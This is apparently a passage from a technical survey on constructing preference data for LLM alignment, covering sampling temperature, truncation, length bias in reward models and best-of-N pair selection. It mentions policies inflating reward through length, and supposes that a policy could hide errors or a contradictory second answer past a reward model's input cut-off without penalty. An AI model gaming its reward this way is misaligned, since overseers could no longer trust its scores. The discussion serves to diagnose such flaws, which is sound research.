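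Other ways of adding variety reduce quality less. *Grounding by Trying* (2024) describes a model that learns to write search queries. Sampling at a temperature of 2.0 made the queries more varied, but varying the worked examples in the prompt while sampling at 0.7 gave comparable variety and more questions with at least one top-scoring query. This scheme also produced the best trained model of the four tested. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), the model first writes a short statement of intent at a high temperature and then the answer at a lower one. In DPO instruction tuning, this gave higher rewards than using one temperature for both steps, at the same level of diversity.

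### InCo-DPO's four temperatures

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed published test of sampling temperature. In its method, a strong model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) writes the first few tokens of an answer and the policy writes the rest. The opening improves the answer, while nearly all of the text remains the policy's own. For the temperature test, the policy was Gemma-2-9B-it and the opening was four tokens long. The researchers sampled five completions per UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the ArmoRM reward model, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

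They also measured how typical each completion was of the policy, with a consistency weight taken from earlier work:

w(x, y) = exp( average over tokens of log[ π(y_t) / Σ_v π(v)² ] )

Here π(y_t) is the probability the policy gives the token actually written, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. That sum equals the average probability of a token the policy samples at T = 1, so a token counts for more than 1 if its probability is above that average. In the three-token example, the sum is 0.54 and the tokens count for 1.30, 0.37 and 0.19. Long completions made of such tokens would have a weight of about 1.14 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.69 at T = 1.5. Wang and colleagues' on-policy data usually had weights above 0.9, and data from other models usually had weights below 0.6.

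The win rates in the table are length-corrected figures from AlpacaEval 2.

| Temperature | Win rate | Score gap | Average score | Consistency weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.9% | 0.0148 | 0.1498 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 71.9% | 0.0153 | 0.1498 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 72.4% | 0.0157 | 0.1498 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 70.6% | 0.0162 | 0.1497 | 0.86 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 widened the score gap by 9% but hardly changed the average score, so the extra gap came from a wider spread of scores. Consistency fell steadily. Wang and colleagues explain the peak at 0.7 as a compromise, because completions are too alike at lower temperatures for the policy to learn enough and too untypical of the policy at higher ones.

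The trends in consistency and score gap fit the mechanism well, but the peak in win rate is weaker evidence. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and the win rates in the table span only 1.8 points. Testing every policy on the same prompts removes some of that error, but probably not enough to separate temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7. Temperature also mattered less than the choice of method. Gemma trained on ordinary on-policy data, sampled at temperature 0.8, reached 68.4%, below all four results in the table, although the researchers had tuned this baseline less thoroughly than their own method.

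### Where lower temperatures stop helping

In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) apply an idea from research on search engines. A search model learns most from hard negatives, which are wrong documents that look right. They argue that a poor answer sampled at a low temperature is the equivalent for a language model, because the model is likely to make that mistake.

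Gemma2-2b-it was trained with three rounds of DPO at different sampling temperatures and evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. Lowering the temperature improved the trained policy down to about 0.9. Below that, the chosen and rejected completions became indistinguishable and the policy got worse. Mistral-7b-it showed the same pattern, with a turning point of about 1.0. Every model tested had a temperature below which repeated samples were largely identical, but that temperature differed between models.

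These turning points are higher than the 0.6 to 0.7 that worked best in InCo-DPO, perhaps because the models differ and the number of completions probably does too. Jin and colleagues used two completions per prompt in their other DPO experiments, and two random draws at a low temperature are often alike. The best and worst of five completions differ more at any temperature, so a builder who draws five can use a lower temperature. When Jin and colleagues drew ten completions for Mistral-7b-it and trained with their own ranking losses, they searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 0.8, which is below the turning point for DPO. That fits the explanation based on the number of completions, though the change of loss may also have contributed.

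Another of their experiments removes the judge's uncertainty. They trained Mathstral-7b-it, a mathematics model, on school maths problems with a correct answer as the chosen completion, and varied only the rejected one. Wrong answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 produced a better policy than wrong answers sampled at 1.0. Both did better than answers to a different maths problem, and completely unrelated text did worst. Because the researchers could check the answers, near-duplicates could not make the labels random. A low temperature is therefore safer for rejected completions when something other than a judge's impression determines which completion is wrong.

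For problems with checkable answers, the difficulty is getting both a right and a wrong completion. If a model solves a problem with probability P per attempt, K attempts include both kinds with probability 1 − P^K − (1 − P)^K. For P = 0.1, that is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. With greedy decoding, P is either 0 or 1, so repeated attempts never produce both kinds.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how P changes with temperature for four models on code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, which was zero for some questions and above zero for the rest. An ideal mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but choosing one temperature to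 suit the number of attempts recovered much of that advantage. Jin and colleagues likewise found that low temperatures were best for one attempt at a maths problem and higher ones were best for more than ten.

Drawing extra samples per prompt can justify either a higher or a lower temperature. Extra samples favour a higher temperature for hard problems with checkable answers, because a single rare success is enough to make a pair. For ordinary chat prompts scored by a judge, they allow a lower temperature, because the best and worst responses in a large group differ even when most are alike.

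### Reward models remain untested

These training experiments all measure the effect on a policy that learns directly from the pairs. The results may not carry over to pipelines that use a separate reward model, because none of the experiments involved training one on completions sampled at different temperatures.

A moderate temperature looks sensible for training a reward model too, but this is an inference from the loss function, and none of these studies measured it. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes later, usually at a temperature of 1, and near-duplicates sampled at 0.3 would cover only a small part of that range. With data sampled at a very high temperature, the reward model soon learns to rank fluent text above broken text by a wide margin, after which such pairs barely change it. It would get little training in telling two fluent answers apart, which is most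 of what it is used for.

### Other temperatures in the same pipeline

A paper on preference training may mention several temperatures, only one of which is used to generate the dataset's completions. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) reports three. The policy wrote completions for training at 0.7 and answers for the final test at a lower temperature of 0.25, to reduce random variation. GPT-4 judged both at 0.05 to make its verdicts nearly repeatable.

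Reinforcement learning adds another sampling temperature. PPO samples fresh completions, called rollouts, throughout training, and the reward model scores the policy as sampled at the rollout temperature. This can affect the temperature at which the finished policy works best. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), a DPO-trained summariser improved as the test temperature fell, while a PPO-trained one got worse, probably because its rollouts had used a temperature of 1.0.

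The test temperature also affects scores. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares policies from several training methods at 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Almost all of them scored highest at 0.7 and considerably lower at the other three. The training data were the same throughout, so these results are not evidence about dataset temperature. They do mean that an experiment comparing dataset temperatures at only one test temperature may favour the data whose policy happens to suit that setting.

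A judge that writes out its reasoning also samples tokens, so it has a temperature too. A low temperature makes a single verdict easier to reproduce, but the choice of judge can matter more. Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for two verdicts on each of 50 pairs at a range of temperatures. The two verdicts matched over 90% of the time for GPT-4 but only about 60% of the time for GPT-3.5.

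Training a judge with a low sampling temperature can make it less accurate than a higher one would. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes a critique and then a score. The judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks for judges was 72.1% when its rollouts were sampled at a temperature of 0.3, 72.5% at 0.7, 74.0% at 1.0 and 73.1% at 1.5. The completions it judged were the same each time, so the result doesn't show what temperature to use for generating completions.

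### Two temperatures in one pair

Some recipes sample the two completions at different temperatures to make them differ more. The idea dates back at least to Meta's Llama 2. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the Llama 2 developers varied both the temperature and the model version to get a second, different source of completions.

In NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, Nemotron 3 Nano answers each prompt twice, at temperatures of 0.9 and 0.3, with top-p off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The same model, at a temperature of 0.9, then judges which answer is more helpful and correct. If the judge returns many ties or unexpected results, NVIDIA suggests widening the gap between the two answer temperatures.

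The drawback of that advice is that if the cooler answer usually wins, any difference in style between hot and cool text helps to predict the label, just as a larger model's habits do in a fixed pair. Suppose an unusual turn of phrase appears in 50% of the hot answers and 30% of the cool ones. By Curci and colleagues' formula, it would predict 60% of the labels if the cool answer always won, 54% if a judge picked the cool answer 70% of the time regardless of phrasing, and no better than chance if the two won equally often. Widening the temperature gap is likely to increase both the difference in style and the cool answer's share of wins.

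The policy could also learn to imitate the lower temperature itself. Suppose the answer is one token, β = 0.1, and the completion sampled at temperature 0.3 always beats the one sampled at 0.9. Pan and colleagues' formula multiplies the reference probability p by the tenth power of the ratio of the 0.3 sampling distribution to the 0.9 one. That ratio is proportional to p^(1/0.3 − 1/0.9), or p^2.2, so the result is proportional to about p^23, which is the original model at a temperature of about 0.04. Real training stops far short of this, and a real judge sometimes prefers the 0.9 completion, but the policy still becomes more predictable, whether or not its answers improve.

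The fixed answer order makes the NVIDIA recipe worse. The judge always receives the higher-temperature answer as A and the lower-temperature one as B, and its output format allows only those two verdicts, so it must pick one even when it detects no difference. If it tends to favour the first answer, it will label higher-temperature answers as better because of their position. Muldrew and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the order. A builder using the NVIDIA recipe could do the same, and could count how often each temperature wins before training on the pairs.

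Temperature can also be confounded with the choice of model. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind the Chinese model TeleChat2.5 took one greedy completion from each of several outside models and several high-temperature completions from its own. Chosen completions could come from any model but needed a score of at least 8 out of 10, with ties going to the team's own model. Rejected completions always came from the team's own model and had to score at least 2 points lower. Greedy completions could therefore be chosen but never rejected. The required score gap removes many doubtful labels but does not correct this imbalance.

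*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) has a milder version of the problem. Its strongest generator, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, samples at 0.25, while its weakest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, samples at 0.80, so lower temperature coincides with a stronger model and higher quality. But a third, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generates two completions, at 0.70 and 1.00, which differ in temperature but not in model.

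Jin and colleagues describe a simpler method that relies more on the judge. The policy generates two completions at temperature 1.0 and two at 0.5, and a reward model ranks all four together. The preference pair can therefore come from either temperature or from both. Temperature still predicts the label if completions from one setting win more often, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

### Published settings

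Most recipes that sample both completions from the policy use a temperature between 0.6 and 1.0. Pools of different models can use a lower temperature, because completions from different models already vary. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, samples all its generators at 0.2. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses 0.6 with six generators and compares all 15 pairs for each prompt.

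The token limits in the table are not all of the same kind. Some stop the generator, while others exclude long samples from training.

| Source | What writes the completions | Temperature | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Versions of one summariser | 0.7 for best-of-N candidates | Under 48 per summary |
| Sun and colleagues | The policy | 0.7 | – |
| Muldrew and colleagues | The policy | 0.7 | – |
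| Jin and colleagues, main results | The policy | 0.8 or 1.0 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, InCo-DPO | The policy, after a stronger model's opening | 0.6 | 2,048 in training, including the prompt |
| NVIDIA | One model, twice | 0.9 and 0.3, top-p 1.0 | 1,024 |
| Curci and colleagues | Fixed pairs of models | 0.2 | 2,048, longer ones discarded |
| *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* | Six models | 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 256 |
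| *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* | Four models, one of them twice | 0.25 to 1.0, top-p 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,536 |
| Wang and colleagues, TeleChat2.5 | Outside models and the policy | Greedy for outside models, high for the policy | Under 8,192 in training |
| *RMB* (test set) | A large pool of models | 0.2 | – |

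## Token limits, truncation and length

A language model normally ends an answer by producing a special end token. If it reaches the token limit first, the text may break off mid-sentence, or one line before the result of a page of correct algebra.

When the token limit cuts off one response, the judge has to compare an unfinished answer with a finished one. Rejecting the unfinished one is reasonable, but the label may reflect where the limit fell rather than which answer was better. Some scoring rules are more lenient. In the reasoning tests in *GlyphBench* (2026), a truncated response still counts as correct if the checker can extract an answer from it. Such a rule favours models that give their answer first, because a model that reasons first may reach the limit before answering.

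Truncation also affects DPO directly. A truncated completion has no end token, so a policy trained on it as the chosen answer gets no example of how to finish. If the training software adds an end token to every stored completion, the result is worse, because the policy learns to stop mid-sentence.

### The judge and the reward model have limits too

Papers usually report the generation limit, but the judge and the reward model also have limits on how many tokens they can read. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) chose limits that fit together, allowing 512 tokens for a prompt, 1,024 for an answer during reinforcement learning and 1,664 for the reward model's training inputs. The longest prompt and answer together take up 1,536 tokens, which leaves 128 to spare. If answers could have been up to 2,048 tokens long, the same reward model would have had to score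 some texts without their endings, even when the generator had finished them.

A judge that writes out its reasoning also has an output limit. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its Olmo 3 models, lists limits of 32,768 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens for the judge used in reinforcement learning. The reasoning model's answers could run to 32K tokens, which would leave almost no room for the question and the judge's instructions unless the developers removed the reasoning first. Generation software usually records why each completion stopped, so developers can easily count truncated completions, but text cut from the judge's input is harder to notice.

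### How often the limit decides the label

Suppose each completion reaches the limit with probability q, independently of the other in its pair. Then exactly one is truncated with probability 2q(1 − q), both with probability q², and neither with probability (1 − q)².

| Truncated completions (q) | Pairs with exactly one | Pairs with two | Pairs with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.3% | 90% |
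| 10% | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| 30% | 42% | 9% | 49% |
| 41% | 48% | 17% | 35% |

The last row uses a rate measured by Wang and colleagues, who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts from several public models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The limit truncated 13% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, 41% after DPO and 38% after the final stage. For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it truncated less than 6% at every stage. The truncated answers rarely repeated themselves, so repetition doesn't explain their length. A limit copied from an older recipe can therefore be far too low for a newer generator.

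If the judge always rejects the truncated completion, and truncation has nothing to do with quality, half of the labels on pairs with exactly one truncated completion will be wrong. That is 9% of all labels when 10% of completions are truncated, and 21% when 30% are. In practice, longer answers reach the limit more often, so these labels train the policy to prefer shorter ones. Judges usually favour longer answers when both are complete, so the same dataset can reward length up to the limit and penalise answers that reach it.

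A fixed pair of generators without a judge has the opposite problem. Suppose the larger model's completion is always chosen, and the limit truncates 30% of its completions and 5% of the smaller model's. Only the chosen completion is truncated in 28.5% of pairs, and only the rejected one in 3.5%. The policy therefore trains on about eight times as many pairs in which an unfinished answer is chosen over a finished one as pairs in which the reverse is true. Curci and colleagues discarded truncated completions to avoid this kind of bias.

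### Discarding, raising the limit or penalising

Discarding every affected pair keeps 81% of the data at q = 0.1 and 49% at q = 0.3. It also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose half of the prompts ask for facts and their responses never reach the limit, while the other half ask for essays and their responses reach it 60% of the time, so the overall rate is still 30%. All the factual pairs survive, but only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the essay pairs do, and these contain the shorter essays. Essays therefore fall from 50% of the dataset to 14%.

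Sampling more completions per prompt keeps more prompts usable. With five per prompt, 66% of the essay prompts would still have at least two finished answers. This doesn't help with the second problem, because the finished answers are still the ones that happened to be short.

Raising the limit avoids the selection, but some models use much of the extra space. When Wang and colleagues raised theirs from 1,024 to 3,400 tokens, truncation almost disappeared for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but fell only from 41% to 26% for Olmo 3 after DPO. The longer Olmo 3 answers had more repetition, lists of resources and closing summaries, and the reward models used as the gold judge scored them lower.

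A higher limit can also waste computation, beyond what the extra tokens require, if each batch waits for its longest answer. In one of the Olmo 3 developers' runs, answers averaged 14,628 tokens under a 32K limit, and waiting this way would have wasted up to 54% of the computation. The developers avoided this by starting a new answer whenever one finished.

The third option is to keep truncated completions and give them a lower score. The best evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning for reasoning models, where rollouts also hit a token limit. It applies only by analogy, because these experiments were about training a policy, not building a preference dataset.

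*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two treatments from DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. One leaves truncated rollouts out of the loss, because a failing score would also penalise the correct steps before the cut. The other subtracts a penalty that grows as the answer approaches the limit:

penalty = λ × max(0, (length − L_safe) / (L_max − L_safe))

With λ = 1, a safe length of 3,000 tokens and a limit of 4,000, an answer of 3,500 tokens loses 0.5 points and one of 4,000 loses 1.

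Excluding truncated rollouts from training has not proved clearly better than counting them as failures. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training in which the token limit rose in stages, so many early rollouts were truncated. Excluding them brought no advantage once the limit reached 32K. Penalising them did no later harm, and models trained with the penalty used their tokens more efficiently. The Olmo 3 developers also tried excluding truncated rollouts and found no consistent improvement.

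One reason may be that a policy can adapt to the limit during reinforcement learning. In *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), answers got shorter early in training under a limit of 3,072 tokens. In *GlyphBench*, training cut the share of responses that reached a 32K-token limit from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average response fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 while accuracy rose.

A stored preference dataset can't adapt in this way, because every model trained on it gets the same truncated completions. The reasoning experiments also use problems with checkable answers, where a missing answer is clearly a failure, while half of a good essay is harder to score. For a preference dataset, it is safer to raise the limit until truncation is rare, then discard the completions that are still truncated and check which prompts have disappeared.

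That advice is based on arithmetic and analogy. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the generation limit of a preference dataset and holds everything else fixed. Such an experiment would take fairly little compute, because models generate text from left to right, so a completion sampled under a limit of 8,192 tokens already contains the text that a limit of 512 or 1,024 would have produced. A researcher could sample once, truncate copies at several lengths, have the same judge label each version and train a model on each.

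### Truncating after the judge has read the answers

In the nearest published experiment, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), Xiao, Chen and colleagues kept the labels given to the full answers but cut the longer completion in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They reasoned that early tokens matter most because later ones build on them, whereas DPO gives every token equal weight.

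To test this, they took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, cut both completions at various points and had a model write new endings. The quality gap between the chosen and rejected completions appeared early and then levelled off. They also checked whether their method would change the ranking by writing new endings for the longer completions and comparing them with the unchanged shorter ones. The original order held in 91.4% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the data.

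The table compares ordinary DPO with DPO on the equal-length pairs, using AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 12.9% → 24.7% | 10.6% → 17.7% | −11% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 16.9% → 28.4% | 14.4% → 21.4% | −15% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 65.9% → 70.4% | 63.3% → 58.2% | −19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 78.4% → 79.7% | 76.1% → 72.2% | −13% |

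The base models improved on both measures. The chat models improved only after the correction for length. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the Llama chat model fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. For the chat models, the main effect may have been to shorten their answers.

Even so, the experiment separates the effect of training on incomplete text from the effect of judging it, while a generation limit combines the two. DPO can learn from incomplete text, at least when the judge has read the complete version. The greater danger in ordinary truncation is probably that the judge chooses the wrong label because it sees only part of each response.

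### How a small preference for length grows

Length causes problems even when no answer is truncated. If longer answers win more often, a reward model can predict many labels from length, and a policy can then raise its score by writing more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this effect from the data to the policy in *A Long Way to Go*, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. The labels came from human judgements of answers to general questions in WebGPT, from upvotes on answers to technical questions in Stack, and from whether a model had been instructed to write a good or bad reply in RLCD.

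| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the researchers compared answers from before and after PPO whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain disappeared, because it had come from a shift from short answers to long ones.

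The Stack policy's answers averaged 257 tokens when the maximum was set at 256, so the software must have truncated nearly all of them. The answers could not get much longer, which may also be why length explains less of the gain on Stack.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. These results can't be fully explained by a preference for long answers that the judges, which were language models, may have had. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty forced the policy to add length by being more descriptive,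 since repetitive padding would have moved it further from the starting model.

In the first two rows of the table, the longer WebGPT answer won only slightly more often than not, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. When the researchers tracked individual pairs during training, the reward model's confidence stayed low on most of them. The pairs with high confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer was the preferred one, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. A reward model can learn length more easily than many of the other differences between answers.

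*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a dialogue dataset with increasing shares of randomly swapped labels. With clean labels, the correlation between reward and length was 0.16. With half of the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, it was 0.39 on a slightly different measure, so the scores partly tracked length instead of being random. This suggests that some of the preference for length comes from the model itself and appears when the labels teach it little.

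Reward models do not always favour longer answers. Singhal and colleagues also trained one on harmlessness labels, where a short refusal is often the best answer. Its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers.

### Where the extra length comes from now

The bias persists in newer data. In the Olmo 3 preference data before filtering, the chosen completion was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of both the GPT-judged pairs and the pairs that relied on model size. In the size-based pairs, this happens because larger models generate longer completions.

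The judge also adds a length bias. When Geng and colleagues replaced size-based labels with GPT-4o's on the same completions, the trained policy's answers became about 200 characters longer. They think this explains why the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length.

DPO can amplify the difference. Its implicit reward sums one log ratio per token, so a longer completion has more terms to adjust. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. With β = 0.1, a 100-token completion gains 0.1 points of implicit reward and a 500-token one gains 0.5. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies this effect as the cause of the wordy answers DPO produces when chosen completions are longer.

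Wang and colleagues found that answers can grow longer even when the preference data favour shorter ones. In their data, the shorter completion won 55.6% of pairs. They trained reward models on these pairs, then used the reward models to train small Qwen and Llama policies. The average answer still grew from about 220 tokens to between 308 and 847, depending on the combination. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so where the average reached 847, many were probably truncated.

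Not all of this growth was bad. In a related comparison, a policy trained directly on the gold judge wrote answers averaging 525 tokens, compared with 424 for a policy trained on the proxy. It also won 75.7% of comparisons against the starting model, while the proxy-trained policy won 66.6%. Adding a length penalty to the proxy reduced the average length to 152 tokens and the win rate to 60.4%. Some answers ought to be longer, and a penalty on every token discourages useful detail as well as padding.

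### Correcting the data, the loss or the reward model

The simplest correction to the data is to balance it by length. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the chosen completion was longer by any given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons while giving much shorter answers. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

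Adding pairs gave more consistent results for the reward model. The researchers made each new pair from a previously rejected answer, now labelled as chosen, and an answer to an unrelated prompt, labelled as rejected. These pairs encouraged the reward model to score answers on whether they fit the question, though they did not target length directly. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

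Correcting the DPO loss for length doesn't change the preference data, so any bias from the judge remains in the labels. Curci and colleagues used a version of the loss that divides each completion's log ratio by its number of tokens, so that long completions don't count for more because of their length. The method in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* reduces the influence of length on the log-probabilities, and it works better when applied to both completions than to only one.

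A third approach corrects the reward model. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small second model to predict the reward from length alone. They trained the main reward model to predict the labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Training alternated between the two models every eight steps, so the small model could fit any bias that remained.

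Zhao and colleagues also note that overall accuracy is a flawed test of such a correction. The longer completion was the chosen one in 58% of their test pairs, so a reward model that scores longer completions higher gains accuracy from its bias. They therefore measured accuracy separately on pairs where the chosen completion was longer and pairs where it was shorter. Their correction lowered accuracy on the first group and raised it on the second. Any builder can run this check, and a large gap between the two figures suggests length bias even when overall accuracy is high.

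### Olmo 3's length control

For its ordinary chat model, Olmo 3 filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the preference dataset, keeping only pairs whose completions differed in length by at most 100 tokens. It did not apply this limit to the other parts, since longer answers help with reasoning tasks. The developers tried several cut-offs and chose among the resulting models by benchmark scores, answer length and their own reading of the answers.

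After DPO, the model with length control wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on some benchmarks, especially in mathematics. The developers almost always preferred its answers when they read them, and accepted the lower scores.

After reinforcement learning, the model that started from the length-controlled version was better than the one that started from the higher-scoring version. It also improved more steadily on most benchmarks, while the other tended to become unstable or decline earlier. The developers suggest this is because answers were limited to 8K tokens during reinforcement learning, and a model that needs fewer tokens for each step can fit more useful work within that limit.

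That explanation is plausible, but the developers call it a conjecture and do not test it by changing the limit for both starting points. In a separate comparison of 8K and 16K limits, benchmark scores hardly changed, though the developers noticed undesirable behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model at 16K and the 32-billion-parameter model at 8K. The evidence is stronger for the practical lesson that a builder who picks preference data by the scores straight after DPO may pick the wrong data if reinforcement learning comes next.

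### Answers longer than the reward model's training data

A low generation limit also means that the reward model trains only on short completions. If the limit is 256 tokens and the policy later writes 1,000, the reward model has to score texts much longer than any it was trained on. No published experiment seems to test this directly, for instance by training one reward model on short completions and another on long ones, then comparing both on long answers.

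The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' reward models, whose scores rose almost linearly with length for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. Correcting this length bias by subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore take too much from long answers. These curves come from an ordinary dialogue dataset, so they can't show what happens far beyond the lengths in the training data.

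The study by Wang and colleagues is more relevant because the length of their policies' answers changed during training. On answers from the starting models, the proxy and the gold judge responded to length in almost the same way. After reinforcement learning had lengthened the answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of roughly 0.1 standard deviations in the proxy's score, while the gold score changed by between −0.05 and +0.04. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the growth in reward that was not matched by gold scores. These results compare answers of different lengths to the same prompt, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the association. Still, a test on the original dataset would have found almost no length bias in these reward models.

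If the software cuts an answer to fit the reward model's input limit, everything after the cut has no effect on the score. A policy could then add errors, repetition or a second, contradictory answer there without penalty, and more training against that reward model would not remove them.

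## How many completions to sample and which two to compare

A generator can write any number of completions to a prompt, but a preference pair contains only two. Builders mostly choose them by one of these rules:

- Two random completions: the generator writes two and the judge compares them.
- Best against random: the judge picks the best of N completions, and the rejected one is a random draw from the rest. UltraFeedback does this with N = 4.
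- Best against worst: the judge finds both ends of the group.
- Fixed points of the score distribution: a reward model scores every completion, and the builder takes, for example, the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one.
- Active selection: a model predicts the judge's scores and its own uncertainty about them, and the builder sends only the most promising pair to the judge.

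The first three rules are the same when N = 2 but differ for larger N. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score gap with two completions is 1.13 standard deviations. With four completions, it is 1.37 for best against random and 2.06 for best against worst. With 64, it is 2.38 and 4.69. Going from four completions to 64 therefore takes sixteen times as much generation but only about doubles the gap.

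### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the scores a reward model would learn from such pairs with unlimited data. It ranks every completion the generator might write for a prompt x by true quality. The quantile F(x, y) is the probability that a new completion is no better than y, so a completion with F = 0.9 is at least as good as 90% of the generator's output.

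The mathematics is simplest when the rejected completion is a separate draw from the generator and not one of the N candidates. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the data exactly, and the learned reward is

r(x, y) = log[ P_best(y|x) / P(y|x) ] + c(x)

Here P is the probability that the generator writes y, P_best is the probability that y is the best of N, and c(x) is the same for every completion to the prompt. For y to be the best of N, no candidate may be better than y and at least one must be y itself, so

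P_best = F^N − (F − P)^N

Any particular paragraph of text has a tiny probability, which simplifies the formula. The difference on the right is then close to N × P × F^(N−1). Dividing by P and taking the logarithm gives

r = (N − 1) log F + constant

The margin between completions at quantiles 0.9 and 0.5 is therefore (N − 1) log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59(N − 1). If the rejected completion is instead the worst of N further draws, the same steps give

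r = (N − 1) log[ F / (1 − F) ] + constant

and the margin between the same two completions is (N − 1) log 9, or about 2.2(N − 1).

Both rewards order completions correctly, but they depend only on rank, so the reward model learns to separate the top half of the generator's answers even if they are almost equally good. The margin between quantiles 0.99 and 0.9 is only 0.095(N − 1) with an independent rejected completion, compared with 2.4(N − 1) with an independently drawn worst one. This difference matters because training pushes the policy towards that range.

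These margins are finite only because a separately drawn completion sometimes scores higher than the best of N, in which case the better completion is recorded as rejected. This happens with probability 1/(N + 1), or one time in nine for N = 8. When both completions come from the same group, a perfect judge never rejects the better one, so the margins can grow without limit. Pukdee and colleagues show that the margins of a reward model with bounded scores still approach those given by the formulas as N grows. For best against random, the average squared difference in margins is at most a constant divided by N − 1. For best against worst, the bound shrinks exponentially, but its rate depends on the probabilities of the single best and single worst completions. For long answers, these probabilities are so small that the bound guarantees almost nothing at a realistic N.

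### Wider margins but fewer comparisons in the middle

A reward model trained on limited data estimates every score with some error. A large N helps because it widens the margin between the best and worst completions, so it takes a larger error to reverse their order. However, the chosen completions then all come from the top of the quality range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. Both completions in a best-against-worst pair fall in the middle half of the range only if all N candidates do, which has probability 0.5^N.

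The table's margins are for the independent versions, between quantiles 0.9 and 0.5. The last two columns give the share of same-group pairs in which both completions are in the middle half.

| N | Margin, best against independent | Margin, best against independent worst | Middle pairs, best against random | Middle pairs, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 18% | 6% |
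| 8 | 4.1 | 15 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 33 | 0.6% | 0.002% |

Two reward models can agree on nearly all pairs in the last row and still rank middling completions quite differently. Pukdee and colleagues measure this risk with connectivity. For any two reward models, they take the average squared difference between the models' margins on the training pairs and divide it by the same average on the pairs that matter in use. Connectivity is the lowest possible value of this ratio. Their bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially as N grows.

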